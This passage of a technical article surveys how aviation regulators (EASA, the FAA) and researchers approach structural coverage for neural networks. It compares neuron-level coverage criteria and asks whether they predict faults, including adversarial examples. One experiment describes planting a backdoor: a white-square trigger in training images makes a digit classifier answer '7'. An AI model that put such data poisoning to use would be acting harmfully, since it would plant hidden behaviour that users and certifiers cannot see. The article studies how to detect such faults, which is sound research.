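The adversarial cases address this problem more directly. A search tool can look for inputs that make the network fail, including ones that no requirement suggests. The search uses the network only to choose the inputs. The correct answers still come from elsewhere, so the network isn't checked against its own output. EASA also considers formal methods promising, but notes that in current research they appear to be limited to small neighborhoods of inputs.

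A final set of objectives, which EASA calls "verification of verification," supports confidence that the network has no unintended behavior. RTCA's supporting material gives structural coverage a similar role. For this step, EASA lists coverage activities in which test cases must cover the requirements, test data must cover the ODD, and the performance evaluation must cover all pairs of ODD parameters. None of these activities concerns the structure of the network or of its code. EASA adds that explaining how the network produces its results further supports confidence that it has no unintended behavior.

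An analyst who finds a gap in structural coverage can read the corresponding part of the program to find out what it does. A gap in operational design domain (ODD) coverage only identifies untested conditions, without showing what the network does in them.

ODD coverage also depends on which parameters are listed. The developers of the runway network might have images for every combination of time, weather, distance and blur, including many taken in the rain at dusk. If all the images show the runway and none shows a wet road, ODD coverage is complete, but the images don't reveal the network's mistake.

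It is also unclear how much coverage is enough. EASA calls for "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness," but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that nobody has determined how to demonstrate it. They overstate the requirement when they say EASA mandates this coverage. The concept paper, which EASA says is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, lists it as an anticipated way to meet an objective.

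The objective about unused functions leaves a similar question open. In a conventional program, developers can put an unused function behind a switch, as with the freighter option. A ready-made network that recognizes runways, vehicles and birds may use many of the same neurons for all three. Developers can ignore its outputs for vehicles and birds, but the calculations behind those outputs can still affect its answer about runways. EASA gives no method for dealing with this.

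### EASA's rules and the joint standard

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe the work as a response to the EU's AI Act. On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists the first proposal but not the second.

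In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent during operation. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the proposal until August 12.

EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities now ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how anyone will detect unexpected behavior once the system is in use. The paper does not mention structural coverage.

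A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is writing the planned international standard, so it has two numbers, SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. The schedule has slipped several times. EUROCAE at one point gave the end of 2025 as the target date. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and the committee's slides, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its June 2026 annual report.

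As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the draft also uses a W-shaped process and the concept of learning assurance, and it leaves DO-178C unchanged for the software that runs the network. Verification covers the data sets, the data processing and the trained model, each against its requirements. They describe unintended behavior as a problem to minimize but mention no structural measure for the network. The first edition will apply only to levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. DO-178C relies most on structural coverage at levels A and B, so a replacement would matter most there.

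Standards for road vehicles have had similar gaps. In 2021 Tambon and colleagues found that ISO 26262 did not address the peculiarities of machine learning. A newer standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covered hazards that arise without any fault, including those from a network that works as trained but not as intended, but it gave no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, specifically for AI in road vehicles.

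### The FAA's approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap, the agency wants to start with simple, less critical uses and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. An early example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA approved a method for Collins to show compliance.

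The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so testers presumably have an unusually good oracle, because they can run the original on any input. The function is also at Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. The project could therefore succeed without anyone deciding what should replace structural coverage for a neural network.

An earlier FAA idea, the Overarching Properties, addressed unintended functions more directly. Tambon and colleagues describe it as a proposed alternative to DO-178C with only three conditions: intent, correctness and acceptability. Acceptability means that any part of the implementation not required for the intended behavior has no unacceptable effect on safety. In the horn program, that part would be the line with the maintenance switch. In a neural network, nobody can tell which weights the intended behavior does not require, so it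 is hard to see how a developer would apply the condition. Tambon and colleagues also note that the properties lacked a clear checklist and had not been widely adopted.

More recently, the FAA has discussed with industry six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behavior, expected error, level of confidence in the output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Developers would write requirements for each and show that the finished system meets them. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished product. None of the six characteristics concerns the network's structure. Data completeness comes closest to ODD coverage, because it requires data across the whole range of valid inputs.

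The FAA defines unintended behavior as the network's output for inputs outside the ODD. A network that mistakes a wet road for a runway on an ordinary approach at dusk therefore makes an error but shows no unintended behavior, and if such roads are rare, its expected error hardly changes. Structural coverage can find unintended functions in conventional code that act during ordinary approaches, such as the maintenance switch that silenced the horn. The FAA's definition leaves out functions of this kind.

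## Coverage criteria defined on neurons and layers

EASA and the FAA do not ask developers to measure coverage inside a network, but researchers have proposed many ways to do it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers from October 2017 to April 2025 and distinguishes coverage of a network's internal states, of its possible inputs and of its output behavior. The criteria for internal states are the most similar to structural coverage, and several of them copy a criterion for code, with neurons in place of statements or conditions.

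### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage after finding that ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% code coverage on every network they tried. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

(neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test x) / (all neurons)

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out that neuron coverage is the counterpart of statement coverage in code. Pei and colleagues wanted to catch mistakes that ordinary test images don't trigger. They assumed that each neuron tends to detect a different feature of the input, so an inactive neuron would mean that the tests had missed something the network had learned.

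A small network from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, is enough to try this out. It has two inputs and two layers of three ReLU neurons, followed by an output layer that we can ignore here:

- a₁ = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂)
- a₂ = ReLU(−2x₂)
- a₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- b₁ = ReLU(2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃)
- b₂ = ReLU(3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃)
- b₃ = ReLU(−a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃)

Three tests, P, Q and R, give these activations:

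| Test (x₁, x₂) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (1, 5) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 7 | 27 |
| Q (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| R (1, −0.1) | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, P covers five of the six neurons, or 83%. Q activates the sixth, a₂, so P and Q together achieve full neuron coverage and R does not add to it.

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "at least one test", but the paper's text makes clear that one test is enough. Taken literally, the formula would give coverage of 83% after P, 33% after Q and 17% after R, since only b₂ is active in all three tests. With no tests, coverage would be 100%.

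Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Usman and colleagues measured it for LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, using the standard set of 10,000 test images. Coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0, 62% with 0.2, 31% with 0.5 and 24% with 0.75. No requirement specifies the right threshold, so a developer can largely determine the result by choosing one.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the kind of mistake they had in mind with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Suppose it mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons that respond to noses and to the color red are both highly active. Few ordinary test pictures show a red nose, and neuron coverage doesn't require one, because a normal face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one. The tests can therefore cover every neuron without including a clown, just as two tests can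 cover every line of a program without revealing that two of the lines cause a division by zero when they run together.

The paper gives only modest support for the assumption that each neuron detects something different. In a digit network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. This shows that different digits activate partly different neurons, but not that each neuron represents a separate rule. Even images of different digits shared more than half of their active neurons.

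### Ranges and rankings of activations

A neuron that is barely active and one that is extremely active both count as covered if they exceed the threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore proposed criteria that record how active each neuron was. They first run the network on its training data and note the lowest and highest output of every neuron. They expect the network's main functions to produce outputs within these ranges and treat anything outside as a corner case. Four of their criteria are:

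- k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range into k equal sections: (sections reached) / (k × neurons)
- neuron boundary coverage: (neurons that went above their highest training output + neurons that went below their lowest) / (2 × neurons)
- strong neuron activation coverage: (neurons that went above their highest training output) / (neurons)
- top-k neuron coverage: (neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test) / (neurons)

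Multisection coverage is meant to test the main functions thoroughly, and boundary coverage is meant to reach the corner cases. Strong activation coverage focuses on the upper end of the activation range, because some research suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful learned patterns. Top-k coverage is meant to identify the most important neurons in each layer.

Ma and colleagues don't match these criteria one by one with criteria for code. Multisection coverage is perhaps most like testing the horn at one altitude in every band, and boundary coverage like a robustness test with an altimeter reading of −3,000 feet. However, a tester knows from the requirements that −3,000 feet is abnormal, whereas when a neuron's output exceeds its training maximum, we know only that no training input produced an output that high.

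In the example network, a₁ and b₃ are the most active neurons in their layers on P, a₂ and b₂ on Q, and a₁ and b₂ on R. Top-1 coverage is therefore four out of six neurons, or 67%, while neuron coverage is 100%.

Some of these measures depend heavily on the number of tests. A single test reaches at most one section of each neuron's range, so full k-multisection coverage takes at least k tests. Ma and colleagues used k = 10,000 on VGG-19, a network that classifies photos, but had only 5,000 test photos. The highest possible score was therefore 50%, which makes the 13.5% they measured hard to interpret. They also counted the different combinations of top neurons that appeared across all the layers. The 5,000 photos produced 4,999 combinations, so the count mostly reflects the number of photos.

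Boundary coverage has a different problem with ReLU neurons. If a neuron was inactive on any training image, its lowest training output is zero. Its output cannot go below zero, so no test can cover the lower side.

### MC/DC between layers

Sun and colleagues considered neuron coverage too weak, since a few training inputs can achieve 100%. They instead adapted MC/DC, treating a neuron in one layer as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. They also allowed a group of neurons, which they called a feature, in place of a single neuron.

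Since neurons have more than two possible outputs, Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change between a pair of tests. A neuron changes sign if it is active in one test and inactive in the other. It changes value if its output differs by an amount that the developer considers significant. This gives four criteria. Each is the share of condition-decision pairs for which some two tests show the required changes:

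| Criterion | Condition, in the earlier layer | Decision, in the later layer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign, and no other neuron in its layer does | changes sign | Q and R: a₁ goes from inactive to 3.9, b₁ from inactive to 6.4 |
| Value-sign | changes value, and no neuron in its layer changes sign | changes sign | (0, 1) and P: a₁ goes from 1 to 9, b₂ from inactive to 7 |
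| Sign-value | changes sign, and no other neuron in its layer does | changes value but not sign | Q and (0.1, −0.1): a₁ goes from inactive to 0.3, b₂ from 12 to 2.1 |
| Value-value | changes value, and no neuron in its layer changes sign | changes value but not sign | (0, 1) and P: a₁ goes from 1 to 9, b₁ from 3 to 22 |

In the examples, a change by a factor of five or more counts as significant. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required a factor of two for sign-value coverage and five for the decision in value-value coverage, and acknowledged these choices were experimental.

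Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. The other three are meant to catch tiny changes to an image that change the network's output. Such a change may alter many activations without switching any neuron on or off, so sign-sign coverage could miss it.

P, Q and R achieve much less sign-sign coverage than neuron coverage. All three a neurons change sign between P and Q, and two do between P and R, so neither combination covers any neuron pair. From Q to R, a₁ is the only a neuron that changes sign, while b₁ becomes active and b₃ becomes inactive. These two tests therefore cover (a₁, b₁) and (a₁, b₃), two of the nine possible a–b pairs, so sign-sign coverage is 22%.

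Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because a neuron that changes sign between two tests must be active in one of them. Usman and colleagues measured both on TinyTaxiNet, a small network that tracks the center line of a runway. Its 7,386 test images achieved 68% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, but 28% sign-sign coverage.

But a covered pair doesn't show an independent effect the way MC/DC does. Between Q and R, a₂ stays active but falls from 2 to 0.2. If it had stayed at 2, b₁ would have remained inactive and b₃ active, despite the change in a₁. So neither covered pair shows that a₁ changed the decision by itself. This problem doesn't arise with Boolean conditions because they have only two values, but a neuron's value can change a great deal while the neuron stays active.

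### Paths and surprise

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) adapt path coverage to neural networks in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* by treating each pattern of active and inactive neurons as the counterpart of a path through a program. They conclude that no practical set of tests can cover all the patterns of a large network.

Other researchers have therefore looked for more manageable kinds of path. According to *Themis* (2024), a criterion called DeepPath follows chains of connected neurons from layer to layer. Even these are numerous, because ten layers of 100 neurons contain 10²⁰ chains that take one neuron from each layer. According to *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), Xie and colleagues proposed Neuron Path Coverage to try to describe how inputs affect the flow of decisions inside the network. This flow is the counterpart of control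 flow in code, which is the order in which a program's statements run.

Surprise coverage has no obvious counterpart in code. As Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, it compares the activations from each test with those from the training data. One way to do this is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average in units of its usual spread. Suppose a neuron had an average activation of 5 on the training data, with a standard deviation of 2. A test that gives 11 then has a surprise of (11 − 5)/2 = 3. For a whole layer, the formula is

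surprise = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the list of activations, μ is the list of their training averages, and Σ is a table of how the activations vary together. The tester divides the range from zero to a chosen maximum into n equal bands, and coverage is the share of bands that contain at least one test.

The aim is a set of tests that ranges from familiar inputs to very unusual ones, but full coverage requires only one test per band of surprise. If a picture of a wet road at dusk and a picture of a snow-covered runway are equally surprising, the tester needs only one of them.

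### The same function with a different score

All these measures depend on the network's structure, just as code coverage depends on the program's structure. Suppose a network has one neuron, h = ReLU(w·x), and the output y = v·h, and the threshold for neuron coverage is 0.5. If w and v are both 1, the test x = 0.4 gives h = 0.4, which does not cover the neuron. If w is 2 and v is 0.5, the same test gives h = 0.8, which does. The two networks give the same output for every input.

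Pei and colleagues scale the activations in some networks before applying the threshold. For each layer, they calculate

scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

This scaling removes the effect of doubling every activation in a layer, but not the effect of rescaling one neuron. Activations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0.67 and 0, so two of the three neurons exceed 0.5. If a developer multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the network still computes the same function. But the activations are now 4, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 1, 0.05 and 0, and coverage falls from 67% to 33%. In the network with only one neuron, the scaling fails because the highest and lowest activations are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

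A threshold of zero, without scaling, solves this particular problem, because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number can't turn an active neuron into an inactive one. Multisection and boundary coverage also stay the same if the developer remeasures the ranges on the same training data, because each range changes in proportion to its neuron's output. But top-k coverage can change, since it compares neurons with one another. In the example network, tripling the incoming weights of a₃ and dividing its outgoing weights by three makes it the most active of the a neurons on P, which raises top-1 coverage from 67% to 83%.

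Even with a threshold of zero, duplicating a neuron can change a test's coverage without changing the network's function. A developer can replace a₁ with 100 identical copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weights. The test P then covers 104 of 105 neurons, or 99%. If the developer instead duplicates a₂ this way, P covers only 5 of 105, or 5%.

Sign-sign coverage has the same difficulty with duplicate neurons that unique-cause MC/DC has with a condition that appears twice in a decision. If the network contains two copies of a₁, they always change sign together, so no tests can show the effect of one while the other keeps its sign. Coverage with P, Q and R falls from 22% to zero. Developers who notice the copies could avoid the problem by treating them as one feature.

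Duplicating neurons alone never changes whether a test set achieves 100% neuron coverage, because each copy is active whenever the original is. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can change it. If the example network had an extra neuron of this kind, such as ReLU(x₁ − 10), P and Q would no longer achieve full coverage, although every output would be the same. Neuron coverage is therefore antiextensional in Weyuker's sense. It can also violate her applicability axiom, because a network may contain a neuron that no input can activate.

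Equivalent programs can reasonably need different tests if one programmer had more chances to make a mistake, but this doesn't seem to apply to the rescaled networks above. Multiplying one weight by ten and dividing another by ten doesn't give the network a new way to be wrong, so the change in coverage doesn't show what still needs testing.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues proposed the criterion Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023. They set out eight requirements for coverage of neural networks, several of which respond to weaknesses of the earlier criteria. For example, a criterion should describe a neuron's continuous output instead of comparing it with a threshold, account for how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose.

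NLC meets these requirements by measuring spread. For one neuron, it is the variance, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. For a layer with m neurons, Yuan and colleagues also calculate the covariance of every pair of neurons, which is positive if their activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. Coverage of the layer is

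NLC = (sum of the absolute values of all m × m covariances) / m²

and coverage of the network is the sum over its layers. No earlier criterion for code works like this. The idea is that tests with a higher NLC have explored more of what the network can do.

Kim and colleagues object that adding tests can lower the result. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. (A ReLU neuron can't output negative numbers, but 20, 0, 15 and 5 give the same variances.) The larger set contains all the original tests, so it explores at least as much of the network and might well find more faults.

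Neuron coverage cannot fall as tests are added, because a neuron that exceeded the threshold in one test remains covered regardless of later tests. The same is true of any criterion that counts events that have occurred at least once, so these criteria satisfy Weyuker's monotonicity axiom.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with the problem by ignoring any new test that doesn't increase NLC. But then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, NLC rises to 25, and adding the other two brings it to 62.5. If the tests with 10 and −10 come first, NLC is 100 and the other two change nothing. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower NLC by up to 10.42%.

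NLC also has no upper limit. A tester who gets 62.5 can't tell whether that is nearly everything or very little, and rescaling the layer to double all its activations would quadruple the score. Yuan and colleagues had already argued that coverage of neural networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of code, and that developers should try to make NLC as high as possible. That may be good advice for someone searching for new tests, and Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful there. But a certifier has to decide whether the testing was enough, and NLC is of little help with that because it depends on the order of the tests and has no maximum.

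These faults seem avoidable in a measure of continuous outputs. For instance, the difference between a neuron's highest and lowest activation is 20 for the first two tests and still 20 for all four, in any order. This measure is crude and has no upper limit either, but it never falls as tests are added. Kim and colleagues suggest that measures based on volume might do something similar for a whole layer, though they expect these to be difficult to compute.

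### Neurons without a purpose

When a line of code has never run, somebody has to explain it, and whoever wrote it had some reason. No one writes an individual neuron for a reason. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) describes deep learning models as "data-driven, not requirements-driven". Engineers can guess what a neuron responds to from the images that activate it, but Pei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't always possible. Even if the guess is correct, engineers have no requirement to compare it with.

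A coverage gap is also very easy to close without explaining it. The *DeepXplore* program picks an inactive neuron, calculates how each pixel affects it, and gradually changes the image until the neuron becomes active. On each of three digit-reading networks, it reached full neuron coverage in less than eight seconds, starting from nine images. Pei and colleagues excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. For code, RTCA's explanatory material rules out closing a gap in this way. *DeepXplore* does have an oracle of sorts, because it compares the answers of several networks and looks for disagreements, but it still chooses tests to activate neurons rather than to check requirements.

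A covered neuron is just as difficult to interpret. Usman and colleagues observe that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and that a network's behavior changes because its neurons take different values. They therefore record how many tests activate each neuron, since activating it once may not be enough. If the runway network misclassifies a wet road as a runway, it probably uses neurons that real runways have already activated many times, so neuron coverage would show no gap either.

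Some newer criteria look for larger units that might have a clearer meaning. Kim and colleagues mention causal coverage, which uses statistical tests to look for cause and effect between neurons. Alshareef and colleagues extract features from the combined activations of a layer and give each feature a weight for its importance. To find the weight, they disturb the feature and measure how much the statistics of the network change. They then divide the range of each feature into intervals, and calculate coverage as

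sum over all features of (weight × share of the feature's intervals that the tests exercise)

An interval counts as exercised if the probability that a test falls into it is at least a small number ε. Alshareef and colleagues estimate this probability from the tests, so the measure can also decrease when somebody adds tests. If one test out of ten falls into an interval and ε is 5%, the interval counts. If somebody then adds 90 tests that all fall outside the interval, the estimate drops to 1% and the interval no longer counts.

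The weights help a tester concentrate on features that affect the network's behavior, but a feature with a high weight may also cause errors. The runway network might have a feature for long, straight, gray surfaces, which would probably get a high weight because it is useful for finding runways. The same feature could make the network mistake a wet road for a runway, and its weight would be the same in both cases.

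## Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Neuron coverage could still be useful for judging tests if test sets with higher coverage reliably revealed more faults. Developers could then use the percentage without knowing what any neuron is for or being able to explain a particular gap in coverage.

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and reveal more faults anyway, so researchers have to compare sets of the same size to check whether neuron coverage predicts faults, as in studies of code coverage. Guo and colleagues list nine studies that measured coverage while adding inputs that cause errors, and five that did so while keeping the size of the set constant.

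A fair comparison needs test sets whose inputs are equally unusual, as well as equal in number. Suppose a researcher replaces 100 of 1,000 runway photos with 100 noisy ones that the network gets wrong, and coverage rises. Either the errors or the noise could be the reason. To find out which, the researcher also needs to try 100 equally noisy photos that the network gets right. If those raise coverage just as much, coverage reflects how unusual the photos are rather than how many faults they reveal.

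### What counts as a fault

In conventional software, a failed test usually leads to a mistake that a programmer can find and correct. A network's wrong answer doesn't come from any particular line, so researchers have counted several different things as faults:

- a disagreement between networks built for the same task, which means at least one is wrong if the input has a single right answer
- an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network change its answer
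- a wrong answer on an ordinary, unaltered input
- a mistake in building the network, such as an error in the training program, a badly chosen setting or corrupted training data

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same network. If the runway network mistakes a wet road for a runway, it has given a wrong answer on an ordinary input. But if every network trained on similar photos makes the same mistake, comparing them reveals no disagreement. And if the network is wrong on no more than the 1% of images its requirement allows, its developers might say that it has no fault.

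Faults are also difficult to count. A program can make a thousand adversarial examples from one photo by altering it in slightly different ways, and it is unclear whether they count as one fault or a thousand. Pei and colleagues accept that this makes the number of such images a poor measure.

Most studies of neuron coverage use adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these were discovered early and are seen as a serious threat. They also say that researchers have hardly evaluated coverage on other faults, which is slightly too strong, because Guo and colleagues describe several studies of errors on natural inputs. The emphasis on adversarial examples is still a weakness in the evidence, because a camera on an aircraft mostly records scenes that nobody has tampered with. Kim and colleagues would prefer to use mistakes that developers have made, but nobody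 has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of these, so they accept deliberately inserted faults as a substitute.

### The first positive results

Pei and colleagues tested their program, *DeepXplore*, on 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photos, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. They counted a fault whenever one network disagreed with the other two for the same task. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 altered inputs that caused such a disagreement.

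These totals don't show what coverage contributed, because the program searches for two things at once. It alters an input to increase

(disagreement between the networks) + λ × (activation of a neuron not yet covered)

If λ is 0, the program ignores coverage. Pei and colleagues compared this setting with λ = 1 in three experiments on digits:

| Experiment | Disagreements, λ = 0 | Disagreements, λ = 1 | Neuron coverage, λ = 0 | Neuron coverage, λ = 1 | "Diversity", λ = 0 | "Diversity", λ = 1 |
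|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 170.8 | 182.7 |

Including coverage reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues still consider the result favorable, because the images were more diverse and many of the lost disagreements may have had the same cause. However, they measured diversity by adding up how much each pixel had changed from the starting image. In this experiment the program could only lighten or darken whole images, so a higher score mostly means a larger change in brightness. Two images can both be much darker than the originals and fail for the same reason. The experiment shows that coverage changed which images the program produced, but not that it revealed more kinds of fault.

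Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the program's images to the training data of three digit-recognition networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with randomly selected or ordinary adversarial images. This practical benefit could come from the search for disagreements rather than from coverage.

In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples raise coverage. They measured coverage by their own criteria on the standard 10,000 test images of digits, then again after adding 10,000 adversarial images. The table gives their results for one network, LeNet-4, and two methods of making adversarial images, JSMA and CW.

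| Criterion | Original images | With JSMA images | With CW images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisection coverage, 10,000 sections | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues concluded that tests designed to raise coverage might be more likely to find defects. But the sets with adversarial images were twice as large, and there was no comparison set with 10,000 more ordinary images. The difference in size matters most for multisection coverage. If each image reached a random section of a neuron's range, 10,000 images would cover about 63% of the sections and 20,000 would cover about 86%, even if none were adversarial. The larger number of images is therefore enough to explain the increase from 39.7% to 52.3%.

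Strong activation coverage didn't change on LeNet-4 or the larger LeNet-5 when Ma and colleagues added the CW images. Yet they describe CW as arguably the most effective method of causing errors with very small changes.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

According to Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2019) found that the apparent success of tests with high coverage was largely due to the programs that made them, which were looking for adversarial examples. A program that alters images until a network fails will find failures whether or not it also measures coverage.

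Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when a program tries to raise neuron coverage. According to Kim and colleagues, the results showed that this could be counterproductive, because the images looked less natural and higher coverage could even go with fewer detected faults. The decrease in disagreements in the *DeepXplore* experiments is consistent with this. A change that activates a new neuron doesn't necessarily bring the image closer to causing an error.

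Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how evenly the network's answers to the generated images were spread over the possible classes. If p is the share of answers in each class, the score is

−(sum of p × log p over all classes) / log(number of classes)

For digits, the score is 1 if the network gives each of the ten answers equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. If half the answers are 3 and half are 8, the score is 0.30. A generator with a low score may find many errors but reveal little about most of the digits. Guo and colleagues report that raising neuron coverage may compromise properties such as an even spread of answers.

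Yan and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, which uses coverage to guide its search, with PGD, an adversarial method that repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. Yang and colleagues later extended the comparison to more datasets and networks. Guo and colleagues report that the adversarial methods found errors more effectively and that higher coverage did not lead to better networks.

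Retraining a network on images from one kind of generator, coverage-guided or adversarial, didn't correct the errors found by the other, so a coverage-guided program may find failures that an adversarial method misses. However, the two kinds of program can also alter images in different ways, and that alone might explain the difference. To find out, researchers would have to run the same program with and without coverage guidance, as Pei and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that counted the inputs or errors a generator produced, but only eight that examined the effect of coverage guidance.

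Some of the counted errors may not be errors. If a program alters a picture of a 7 until it looks like a 1, a network that answers "1" is right, but an automatic count records a failure. Guo and colleagues report that Riccio and colleagues (2023) checked generated images and found that the correct label had often changed. This problem affects both adversarial and coverage-guided methods, but a coverage target makes it worse if it encourages less natural images.

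Yuan and colleagues (2023) make the strongest recent case for coverage as a guide. They found that their criterion, NLC, performed better than earlier ones. Kim and colleagues, who criticize much of that study, describe its experiments on generating tests as properly designed. But they found that the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the NLC score on every network and dataset they tried. If that layer produces the network's output, NLC depends mostly on outputs rather than internal structure, and its success is only weak evidence for measuring coverage inside a network.

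### Comparing test sets of equal size

Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and the rate of wrong answers on natural images. Usman and colleagues later ran three experiments on digit networks, keeping the size of the test set constant. They used 14 versions of the coverage criteria, including neuron coverage with four thresholds and the four kinds of MC/DC between layers.

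In the first experiment, each set had 800 images of between one and ten different digits. In the second, Usman and colleagues replaced up to 100 of 1,000 normal images with adversarial ones. The third used a network with a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images to teach the network to answer "7" whenever the square appears. The network was right on 98.6% of normal test images but on only 10.4% of those with the square, about what it would score by answering "7" every time. They then replaced up to 100 of 1,000 normal test images with images that contained the square.

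| What increased in the test set | Versions for which coverage rose, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Number of different digits | 11 |
| Adversarial images | 10 |
| Images with the white square | 5 |

This is better evidence than the *DeepGauge* experiment, but it doesn't show how strongly coverage responds. Usman and colleagues divided each change in coverage by the difference between the largest and smallest changes for the same version. A rise of 0.1 percentage points can therefore get the same normalized score as a rise of 50. The adversarial experiment also didn't include equally altered images that the network still classified correctly, so the alterations, rather than the misclassifications, could have raised coverage.

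The backdoor experiment matters most for certification, because a backdoor is the kind of unintended function that coverage should help to find. When the test set contained the trigger, neuron coverage didn't rise at any of the four thresholds, and neither did any kind of MC/DC. Four of the 14 versions gave lower coverage.

Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage did rise when the test set included images with the trigger, a white square. On the normal images, no neuron exceeded its highest training output more than about once. With 100 triggered images in the set, one neuron did so about 65 times. The backdoor therefore measurably changed neuron outputs, but only after the testers had added the white square. On the standard tests of three digit-recognition networks, strong activation coverage was only about 1%, so a tester who didn't know about the square would have had to investigate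 nearly every neuron.

A tester who has images with the square and knows the correct answers can see that the network gets them wrong without measuring coverage. Coverage would be more useful for choosing which unlabeled images to label. But Guo and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues (2022) got better overall results from DeepGini, which measures how uncertain the network is about its answer, than from coverage.

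Surprise coverage, which compares activations with those from the training data, has done somewhat better than criteria based on individual neurons. According to the survey, Yan and colleagues (2024) used test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images and found that surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while coverage under the neuron criteria did not. Wang and colleagues (2024) also found surprise coverage more informative about natural errors. One version ranked images better than measures of uncertainty did. Unlike neuron coverage, however, surprise coverage was not very sensitive to the number of classes in a test set.

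Zhou and colleagues (2025) found some correlations between coverage and errors, but these varied with the dataset, the size of the test set and the method of detecting errors. A developer therefore can't easily tell which of these results will apply to a new network.

### The dispute over ranking test sets

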